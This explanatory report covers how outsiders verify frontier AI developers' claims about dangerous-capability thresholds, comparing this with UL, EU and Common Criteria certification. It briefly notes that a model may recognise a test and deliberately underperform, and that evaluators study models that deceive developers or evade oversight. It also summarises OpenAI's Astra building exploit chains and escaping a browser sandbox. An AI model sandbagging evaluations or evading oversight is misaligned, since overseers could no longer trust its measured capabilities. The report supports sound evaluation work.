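# Third-party verification of frontier AI models against named capability thresholds

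## What a capability threshold is and what it means to verify one

Third-party verification of a frontier AI model is a check, by someone outside the company that built the model, on the company's claims about what it can do. These are claims that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human guidance or helping an amateur make a known pathogen. Customers, insurers and governments have to decide whether to believe them. Developers have made the release of their models, and sometimes further training, depend on whether the models have these capabilities.

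A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many different tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering questions about viruses. The best-known developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

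### The rule that a threshold serves

A capability threshold is a named level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said that stronger protections are needed. A capability can be both dangerous and useful. A model that finds unknown flaws in a web browser, for example, helps thieves as much as it helps the people who maintain the browser. Protections also have drawbacks, because filters turn away honest researchers and tight security slows the developer's own staff. Developers therefore try to decide in advance which abilities would justify the protections. A developer's safety framework is the published document that names its thresholds and sets out what follows when a model reaches one. Its rule is that if a model reaches level X, protections Y must be in place first.

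OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. These safeguards are refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that prevent misuse. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and it needs safeguards while it is still in development. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework also calls for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet that level's standard.

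Each threshold is based on a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most common threat models across the industry cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other means available. Labels don't have consistent meanings across companies. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", while OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones.

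Anthropic has also loosened the "then" half of the rule. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists, for each threshold, the company's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The plan and the recommendation can differ considerably. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round a model's refusals or misuse a stolen copy. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones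 to a wider set of uses, and to develop policy recommendations for early detection.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. They would start with a threshold based on whether the developer can still reliably monitor what the model does, which concerns the developer as much as the model.

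### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, introduced the idea of safety policies based on capability thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later.

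By December 2025, METR counted twelve signatories that had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All of these frameworks except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's contain capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six other signatories with no framework at that date, including Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI. An outsider can still measure the models of a company that has named no threshold, but there is no threshold statement to verify.

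The frameworks also change, so a verdict has to name the version it applies to. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and the May version reworded the threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some thresholds also give a verifier little to measure a model against. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

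### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification

People use these words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about what outsiders have established. Suppose a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model, includes this sentence: "Model M does not give novices significant help in producing known biological weapons."

Evaluation measures a model's performance. An evaluator might ask Model M two hundred questions about laboratory procedure and report that it answered 62 percent correctly, against 40 percent for trained biologists. (These figures, like the system card's sentence, are invented.) The result would be just as good if the system card didn't exist. But it can't establish whether the card's sentence is true, because a score of 62 percent doesn't define how much help is "significant".

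To verify the sentence, an outside party, private or governmental, checks whether it is true. The verifier looks up what "novices" and "significant" mean in the developer's framework and checks whether the tests cover the steps at which novices usually fail. It may repeat some of the tests. It then judges whether the conclusion follows from the results, and may have to report that the evidence is inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, distinguishes confirmation, in which the outsider examines or reruns the developer's own tests, from robustness work, in which the outsider tries to refute the claim with its own methods. A reviewer doing confirmation might notice that a test meant to detect weapon-building ability measures only general microbiology.

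Outside assessors can verify a developer's claim about a threshold by reviewing its methods and results, without running the model themselves. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, it had to determine whether a malicious user could train the model to reach the High level. This required large training runs that few outside the big laboratories could carry out. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their recommendations and explained its reasons for any it rejected. The review was a real check on OpenAI's reasoning but a weaker one on the raw results, which the assessors had to take from OpenAI.

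An audit includes evaluation and verification and extends them to the organisation. For Model M, an auditor would also check whether the tested version was the one on sale, whether managers pressed the safety team to sign off early, and how well the company guards the model against theft. Brundage and colleagues support this wider scope, arguing that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

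Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a written standard. Rather than use the system card's sentence, a certifier would issue its own statement that Model M conforms to a particular edition of a particular standard. No such standard exists for capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that frontier capability evaluations had no technical standards, and in September 2026 the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said there were none even for how they and the companies work together. Outsiders can evaluate, verify and, with enough access, audit a frontier model today, but nobody can certify that one is below a threshold the way a laboratory certifies an electric heater.

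### Below the threshold, at the threshold, or safe enough anyway

A developer can make three different claims about a model and a threshold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The evidence that a model is below a threshold is a search for the capability that found nothing, so it is only as strong as the search was thorough. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, that it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or that the testers used a poor harness (the tools, prompts, memory and control software through which a model works on a task). Testers try to exclude these other explanations through elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's strongest performance, and often by using a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Even so, the claim gets harder to support as models improve. Anthropic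 (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

A claim that a model has reached the threshold is a claim of presence, and a few good demonstrations can provide strong support for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) designated the company's model Astra as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity. Outsiders can check such results without trusting OpenAI,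 and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. But the list of flaws doesn't show how much the researchers guided the model, and OpenAI's definition of Critical requires that it work without human guidance. So even a claim of presence may need a verifier who can see how the work was done.

Developers have come to favor a statement that falls between these two. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, before OpenAI had reached a conclusion about Astra, the company said it could not rule out the Critical level. Strictly, this leaves the model's ability open, so a verifier could confirm only that the tests were inconclusive. The statement still had practical effects, as OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

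The remaining claim is that the safeguards are sufficient even though the model has reached the threshold. This claim is about the whole product, including its filters and access rules. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to software developers and all subscribers on several paid plans. OpenAI says Terra meets the Critical threshold, and the model keeps the protections built for Astra. The case for selling it therefore depends entirely on those protections. The relevant evidence comes from people who try to break the safeguards and from records of who gets access, while measuring Terra's capabilities more thoroughly would add almost nothing.

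From here on, this report mainly concerns two claims about capability: that a model is below a threshold, and that it has reached one. Outsiders probably have more reason to be suspicious of a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold, because a developer that wrongly makes this claim avoids the burden of protections. If it wrongly claims that the model has reached the threshold, it takes on that burden unnecessarily, although the claim may also be good advertising.

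### The verifiers

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in an NPR interview that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. These are the ones that come up most often.

| Verifier | What it is | Field |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British government body | Dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack; safeguards against biological misuse |
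| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) | US government body | Dangerous capabilities; safeguards against biological misuse |
| METR | Nonprofit | How long and complex a task a model can complete on its own |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Scheming: whether a model deceives its developers or evades their oversight |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology, including a test of practical virology knowledge |
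| Irregular | Security company | Offensive cybersecurity |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Model behaviour, and tools for examining it |

Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release tests by the British and American institutes have found safety problems, which developers then fixed. But finding a fault in a model is different from confirming a claim about it, and much of the outside work consists of finding faults or taking measurements. OpenAI brought in outside laboratories to test GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, and biology and cyberattack capabilities. It describes their evaluations as a supplement to those under its own framework, and OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-5 had reached a threshold.

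Certifiers know what an electric heater is for, so they can list its conditions of use and test for them. They can't list all the conditions of use for a frontier model, because nobody, including its developer, knows everything it will be used for.

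## How product certifiers vouch for products without usage data

A phone charger can carry a safety mark before any customer has used one. At that point the certifier has no deployment data, meaning records of how people use the product and what harm it does. It works from a written standard, a few samples and a contract that lets its inspectors into the factory. The best-known American certifier is UL Solutions, usually called UL, which began as Underwriters Laboratories and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. According to UL's guide for manufacturers, *FUStart* (2023), its marks appear on tens of billions of products each year.

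Certifiers have their own standards to meet. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products, ISO/IEC 17067 for the design of certification schemes and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012) describes the aim of certification as confidence that a product "fulfils specified requirements", which is narrower than a promise that the product is safe. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023), the contract for factory inspections, bar a manufacturer from suggesting in its advertising that UL guarantees the product's safety.

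### A category in place of a survey of users

The manufacturer first sends samples of the charger and a file on it to UL Solutions. UL says applicants should expect to provide details of all critical components, the dimensions, the openings in the casing, the power connections, the labels and the factory's test equipment. UL then assigns the charger to a product category.

A phone charger likely falls under the category described in UL's *Power Supplies for Use with Audio/Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment*. The category covers stand-alone power supplies that are rated at 600 volts or less and feed such equipment through an external connection. Each unit carries a label with its input and output ratings. UL's investigation doesn't include the effects a power supply may have on the equipment connected to it, so UL's verdict on a charger could be correct even if the charger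 slowly ruined a phone's battery.

UL doesn't need data on how people use their chargers. A charger turns mains electricity into a low voltage. People mistreat it in a few familiar ways, such as dropping it, covering it with a blanket, or plugging it into a damaged phone, and an engineer can list most of them in an afternoon.

### Accident history written into the standard

The standard for this category is UL 62368-1, the American version of the international standard IEC 62368-1. It covers audio, video, computing and office equipment for homes, offices and schools, and UL Solutions (2023) confirms that this includes power supplies. Committees of engineers from manufacturers, laboratories and public authorities write such standards, drawing on what they know about how electrical equipment has hurt people.

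IEC 62368-1 turns that knowledge into numerical limits by sorting electrical sources into three classes according to their effect on the human body. A person may feel a class 1 source, but it doesn't hurt. A class 2 source can hurt but doesn't normally injure anyone, and a class 3 source can injure. For steady direct current, the class 1 limit is 60 volts. UL requires every low-voltage output in the charger's category to be class 1. The mains electricity inside the casing is class 3, so the designer has to put two layers of protection, or one reinforced layer, between it and the user.

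A tester who measures five volts at the output can judge the risk of shock before any customer uses the product. People have been shocked in the past, physiologists have measured what currents of different strengths do, and a standards committee has used the findings to set a limit.

The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO, 2025) recommends that requirements be written, where possible, as results with limiting values and tolerances, so that different certifiers apply them consistently. It also allows general requirements such as "safe to use". Most capability thresholds for AI models are closer to these general requirements than to a numerical limit such as 60 volts.

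### The type test and its abuse tests

UL's engineers, or an outside laboratory whose results UL accepts, now put the samples through a type test, whose results are taken to apply to every unit made to the same design. Much of the test is deliberate abuse. The testers drop the charger from about a metre onto a hard surface, short-circuit its output, overload it and block its ventilation openings. They disable components one at a time to check whether any single failure could start a fire or put mains voltage within reach of a finger. They also apply a far higher voltage to the insulation than it will meet in normal use.

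These tests can stand in for years of hard use by careless owners because a charger responds to a short circuit in a laboratory just as it does in a bedroom. The charger cannot detect that it is being tested, and the tester doesn't have to find a way to elicit its full performance.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to show that its staff are competent, its instruments are calibrated and its methods suit the job. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory and confirms that it meets these requirements. An accredited laboratory's test report can be long. *Test Report IEC 62368-1* (2024), which SIQ Ljubljana in Slovenia prepared for the American company Blues, runs to 155 pages.

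All of this evidence concerns the units tested. Accordingly, UL's certificate for a range of power supplies from the Taiwanese maker Phihong confirms that UL evaluated "representative samples" (UL, 2024). Someone still has to take responsibility for the claim that the millions of chargers customers will buy match those samples. In the simplest scheme in the ISO draft, the certifier vouches only for the type, and the manufacturer declares on its own account that later units match it. Under UL Solutions' contract terms, the manufacturer also declares that a charger conforms by putting the mark on it, but UL keeps visiting the factory to check.

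### Review, and permission to use the mark

Before UL authorises the mark, someone other than the tester reviews the results. International Accreditation Service's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17065:2013* (2023), a course handbook for certifiers' staff, explains that the people who review the file and make the decision must be independent of the evaluation. According to a UL Solutions process sheet (2024), a project handler settles technical matters and a project reviewer sends out the authorisation notice. The review adds no new facts about the charger, but is meant to catch a tester who applied the wrong edition of the standard, skipped a test, or got too friendly with the client.

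UL Solutions' *Product Submittal Process FAQ* explains that when a product fails, the company sends a letter listing the requirements it missed, and the manufacturer may then change the design and ask for a retest. UL will also look at an early design and point out likely failures before the manufacturer has bought any parts. Knowing the requirements in advance doesn't make the test less valid, because a charger redesigned to survive a short circuit does survive short circuits.

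When the charger passes, UL turns the test results into a document called the Follow-Up Services Procedure, which describes in detail how the approved charger is built. An inspector usually has to see a new factory's first production run before any marked chargers ship.

### Unannounced inspections

UL can't watch every unit being made. UL Solutions tells manufacturers that its inspectors usually visit at least four times a year for electrical appliances and similar products, normally without warning. It says they pick a product at random from the line and compare it with the Procedure.

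UL Solutions' *Behind the UL Mark* (2026) follows inspector Adam Kody around a control-panel factory in Illinois. The factory's staff open the products for him because he isn't allowed to take them apart or put them back together. He looks for the same components the laboratory saw during the original certification. On one product he checked for a barely visible hole, and also checked the paint, since some products need a corrosion-resistant coating.

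UL Solutions' contract gives its inspectors "free, unannounced, immediate" access to factories and storage sites during working hours, and to production records. UL may also take samples from shops. A factory can't require an inspector to sign a waiver before entering, because the contract makes any such waiver void in advance.

Where an inspector takes samples affects what they can find. The ISO draft points out that samples from shops can reveal damage from transport and storage, but by then customers already have the goods. Factory samples reveal a fault while the manufacturer can still hold back the batch.

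The manufacturer has to run its own tests and keep the records, so trust doesn't rest solely on a few visits a year, which would be a thin basis for it. UL (2023) describes the inspector's job as a countercheck on the manufacturer's quality system. UL's contract and guides establish what inspectors may do and what manufacturers have promised, but they don't show how often an inspector catches a bad charger.

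### How a product loses the mark, and how incidents change the standard

If the inspector finds a different capacitor from the one on file, he issues a variation notice. The manufacturer can then make the chargers conform to the Procedure, remove every reference to UL, or scrap them. It may also appeal while holding the stock at the factory. If the manufacturer breaks the contract, UL Solutions may end the agreement immediately and take back the unused labels. The mark can also lapse on a charger that has no fault, because when a committee revises the standard, UL sets a date after which the old design can carry the mark only if it passes any new tests UL requires.

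The mark covers the charger as it left the factory. If someone later modifies a certified product, only a new on-site evaluation can establish whether it still complies, according to *UL Question Corner*, a column in the electrical inspectors' trade journal *IAEI Magazine*.

The certifier receives some information about the charger once it is on sale. The UL Solutions contract requires the manufacturer to tell UL promptly when it reports a possible hazard to a government agency, and when it learns that the product could create a substantial danger to users. The manufacturer must also keep a record of complaints about compliance and show it to UL on request. This information covers harm and includes very little about how people use the product. UL should hear about a fire caused by charging a phone under a pillow, but it may never learn how many people charge their phones that way.

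Such reports can lead to recalls and give the committee a reason to change the standard. Hoverboards, the self-balancing electric scooters, went through this cycle unusually fast. They sold in large numbers in 2015, when no safety standard covered the complete device. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states from the start of December 2015 to mid-February 2016. UL published requirements for the boards' electrical systems early in 2016, the commission told manufacturers and sellers to meet them, and that July ten companies recalled about 500,000 boards. The standard came within months, but two families had already lost their homes. Certification without deployment data depends on earlier accidents, and with a new kind of product those accidents happen to the first buyers.

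### Self-declaration and notified bodies in Europe

In the European Union, the manufacturer of an ordinary charger doesn't need an outside certifier. It tests the charger or pays a laboratory to test it, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the charger meets EU law, and puts the CE mark on it. If it followed the European version of the standard, the authorities presume that the charger meets the corresponding legal requirements. Paying a laboratory doesn't make this certification, because the ISO draft classes an outside body's work as the provider's own if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

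For riskier goods, such as gas boilers, lifts and all but the simplest medical devices, EU law requires assessment by a notified body. This is an outside assessor, usually accredited, that a national government has designated and reported to the European Commission. Its four-digit number then appears next to the CE mark. A CE mark without a number means that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU requirements, possibly without any outside check.

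Depending on the product and the certification route the manufacturer chooses, a notified body may test a sample of the product or assess the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, buying, making and checking. Quality-system assessment failed badly in France.

### PIP: a quality system in order and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world until 2010. From 1997, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was its notified body and assessed its quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also examined the design file, which listed a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

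TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. According to the facts the German courts put before the Court of Justice of the European Union, they never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined in that time. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the unapproved materials before the auditors came. PIP would have found it harder to hide the substitution in its accounts, because it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

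The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud, which ten years of audits had missed, in March 2010, when it inspected the plant after reports that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. Estimates of how many women had the implants by then range from 300,000 to 400,000. A later review by the EU's scientific advisers confirmed that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, but found no convincing medical reason to remove intact ones as a precaution.

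A court in Marseille convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts disagreed about what TÜV had owed the patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman whose implants had been removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany's highest civil court that June. In 2020, the same court ruled in another PIP case that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, the country's highest court overturned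 that ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable in 2021.

The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation changed the rules by requiring notified bodies to make at least one unannounced audit every five years, in addition to the scheduled ones, and to test samples during unannounced audits. At UL's usual rate for electrical appliances, a charger factory would receive about twenty visits in five years, most of them unannounced.

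The courts disagreed about TÜV's liability, but on the EU court's reading, the law didn't routinely require the checks most likely to expose the fraud, so a certifier could meet its legal duties and still miss it. An assessor who reads only procedures and results can tell whether a company's account is consistent, but a dishonest company can make a false account consistent. The outside assessors of OpenAI's gpt-oss similarly took the company's word for the raw results, although there is no sign that OpenAI abused their trust.

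### Common Criteria, the closest relative in software

Software, like physical products such as chargers and implants, has a certification scheme. The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are a set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Around thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, within limits.

The scheme separates the criteria for a product category from the claims about a particular product. A protection profile, usually written by a government agency or an industry group, sets out the criteria for a category such as firewalls. It lists the threats a product must resist, the security functions it needs, and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. The vendor then writes a security target, which identifies the exact version and configuration submitted and sets out the vendor's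 claims about it. In this document, the vendor may also claim conformity with a protection profile. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Traditional evaluations also carry an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level reflects how much evidence the laboratory examined and how thoroughly, though people often mistake it for a measure of how secure the product is. At the lower levels the laboratory works mainly from documents and tests, while at the top it expects a mathematical treatment of the design. The laboratory also tries to break into the product, which is the security equivalent of the drop test. It assumes an attacker with a stated amount of time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product, so a pass means the product resisted attackers up to that strength.

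Buyers most easily go wrong on the assumptions. A widely used protection profile for routers and other network devices assumes that the device does no general-purpose computing, that its owner keeps it in a physically secure place, and that its administrators are trustworthy and install updates regularly.

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, a fairly high level for a commercial product. The protection profile behind it assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile, and threats no worse than casual or accidental attempts to get past the security. It expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. The certificate was accurate, but it was of little use to a company that connected its Windows machines to the open internet, where determined attackers could reach them.

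It's hard to know how much the scheme has improved security. The US Government Accountability Office examined the American branch in 2006 and found that it lacked good measures of its effectiveness. Even so, the separation of profile, target and assumptions seems worth copying, because the vendor must write down a claim that a laboratory can refute, and the buyer can see when the claim stops applying. Nobody has written a protection profile for a model designed for general-purpose work.

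### What has to be true for this to work

Certifiers can do without deployment data under four conditions, and the cases above show what each of them contributes.

Certifiers can vouch for a product without usage data only if its category has a limited range of uses and operating conditions. UL can list what people do to a charger because a charger does one thing, and the Common Criteria list the environments in which a router may operate and exclude all others. A general-purpose model is hard to certify this way because nobody can draw up such a list for it.

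A certified product has to stay the same, so that the unit a customer buys matches the one that was tested. This is why inspectors check for tiny holes and the right paint. PIP's customers suffered because the implants they received differed from the one described in the file. Copies of an AI model are more nearly identical than any factory's products, but the developer can change the model, its tools or its filters overnight without changing the product's name.

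Certification criteria need a known link to harm. A 60-volt limit is a useful test of a charger's safety because people have measured what electricity does to the body. No comparable measurements link a model's score on a set of virology questions to the chance that somebody uses the model to make a weapon.

Certification also requires that news of incidents reach the people who write the standard. They can tighten a lax charger standard after complaints, recalls and fires, and reports of ruptures exposed the breast implant maker PIP after audits had failed to. With a frontier model, the most important harms are too severe to wait for and learn from afterwards, and a user who gets dangerous help from a model has good reason not to report it.

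## Turning a named threshold into a test that can be failed

Two careful testers may interpret the same capability threshold differently, unlike a charger's 60-volt limit, which means the same to every tester. So before anyone can verify a developer's statement about a threshold, somebody has to decide which results would show that the statement is false.

### The wording of five thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual only if it goes beyond what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

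A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the exploit condition if, with tools but without human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against attack. The model meets the attack condition if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish.

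These definitions date from April 2025 and still seem to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August announcement that the press reported as a rewrite, promised only to "evolve" the framework and gave no date. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, but no new thresholds appear to have followed. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

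The same definitions appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Under that framework, harm is severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older document requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In Anthropic's wording of early 2026, before its revision in May, CB-1 covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns stronger attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's first Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological,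 radiological and nuclear weapons, in the September 2025 edition, covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to add to expected harm at a severe scale.

The table divides each wording into the same five parts. Italics mark the parts a tester could reproduce or count more or less as written.

| Threshold | Actor | Starting point without the model | Task | Degree of help | Size of harm |
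|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | *Person with a basic technical background* | *Tools available in 2021* | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" | Not in the definition |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | *The model itself, with tools* | None | *Working exploits for unknown flaws*, or a novel attack on hardened targets | *Complete: no human intervention, or only a goal* | Not in the definition, apart from "critical systems" |
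| Anthropic CB-1 | *Person or group with basic technical training* | Not stated | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | "Significant" | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 (early 2026) | Expert-backed team with moderate funds | Not stated | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | "Significant" | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, first weapons level | Low to medium resources | Not stated | Reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm | Severe scale |

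The actor is usually the easiest part to reproduce, because a tester can recruit biology graduates. The starting point is harder, because a control group limited to the tools of 2021 would have to work without the AI answers that search engines now supply, and arguably without papers published since then. But a fixed starting point keeps the threshold from changing as new models come out. If OpenAI measured help against whatever else was on the market, the second of two equally capable models to be released would seem to add almost nothing.

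The words "meaningful" and "significant" can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they have no number attached. Suppose testers are studying a task that involves a weapon. No laboratory will let them carry it out, so they use a harmless stand-in, which 20 percent of novices finish without a model and 30 percent finish with one. One verifier could honestly call that difference meaningful and another could disagree. They could avoid the dispute by agreeing before the trial on what increase would count, such as a doubling of the success rate.

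Testing a model can't measure the size of the harm. That estimate comes from the threat model, which a verifier can read and criticise but can't run as a test.

A danger that can't be measured may also not get a threshold at all. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks where it can build tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. It has none for nuclear weapons, partly because much of the relevant information is classified and nobody can study the subject fully outside classified settings.

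### Working through the Critical cyber definition

A verifier can turn the exploit condition into a list of yes-or-no questions. The right-hand column gives the evidence OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, when it designated Astra Critical.

| Question | What would settle it | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Were the flaws unknown? | Confirmation from the software's maker | Two zero-days in one test, and more in expert-led work |
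| Do the exploits work? | A rerun on a clean, current copy | Commands ran on the host computer, and an ordinary user account gained full control |
| Were the targets hardened? | A list of the defences switched on | A hardened browser and a hardened operating system |
| Do they include the most severe flaws? | An independent severity rating | A test set of high-severity flaws, and an escape from the browser's sandbox |
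| Did the model work alone? | Complete logs of every run | Not described in detail |
| Were there "many" systems? | A number agreed in advance | No count |
| Were the systems "critical"? | A list agreed in advance | No list |

Astra's 100 percent score on ExploitBench is OpenAI's best-looking result but the least relevant to the definition. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, whereas the exploit condition requires flaws that nobody has reported. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the answers might have been in the model's training data.

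It therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. It also found two zero-days and used them in a chain of exploits, which was direct evidence that the proxy test had not been designed to produce. OpenAI began reporting the zero-days to the maintainers.

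The strongest evidence came from assessments led by human experts. Astra built a chain of exploits that ran when a browser opened a web page, escaped the sandbox meant to contain hostile code, and executed commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to raise an unprivileged user to "root", the account with full control of the system.

A verifier could confirm these results by running the exploits on a clean machine, or refute them by showing that a maintainer already knew about the flaws or that the chain fails on a current version. Establishing that the model worked alone would be harder. "Expert-led" may mean only that experts picked the targets and judged the results, or that they also steered the model when it was stuck. OpenAI's summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the definition's requirement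 of no human intervention because it would allow a hint at one step out of ten.

The Critical threshold also depends on how many systems count as "many." OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes even the lower High level as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. On that reading, developing one such exploit doesn't separate High from Critical. The difference lies in the number of systems, the range of severity and the absence of human help, and OpenAI has put no figure on any of them. The definition also leaves open how often a model must succeed, and with what harness and budget, to count as able to do the task.

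The attack condition requires different checks: whether the instructions contained only a goal, whether the model got from the first break-in to the final objective on a defended network, and whether the strategy was new. Evaluators can check the first two on a practice network, but judging novelty would need a panel of experienced attackers, who may well disagree. OpenAI's post includes no result aimed specifically at this condition. OpenAI didn't need one, since meeting either condition is enough.

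A verifier who tried to reproduce the findings on the public product might fail without refuting OpenAI, because the published test results come from a version with the wider access that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders. On the available evidence, the designation looks well supported on working exploits but under-documented on quantity and independence. OpenAI based it on an overall judgment of the evidence, so an outsider could repeat every test and still have to decide whether the combined results justified the designation.

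### Proxy tests and the Virology Capabilities Test

Exploits are unusual because testers can produce real ones on a spare computer. For biological weapons they need a proxy test, which measures something safe in place of a harm nobody can test directly. OpenAI calls its automated proxy tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The framework's chapter on measurement doesn't give these scores. A verifier would need to know them and when OpenAI chose them, because a company that sets a threshold after seeing the results can place it above its model's score.

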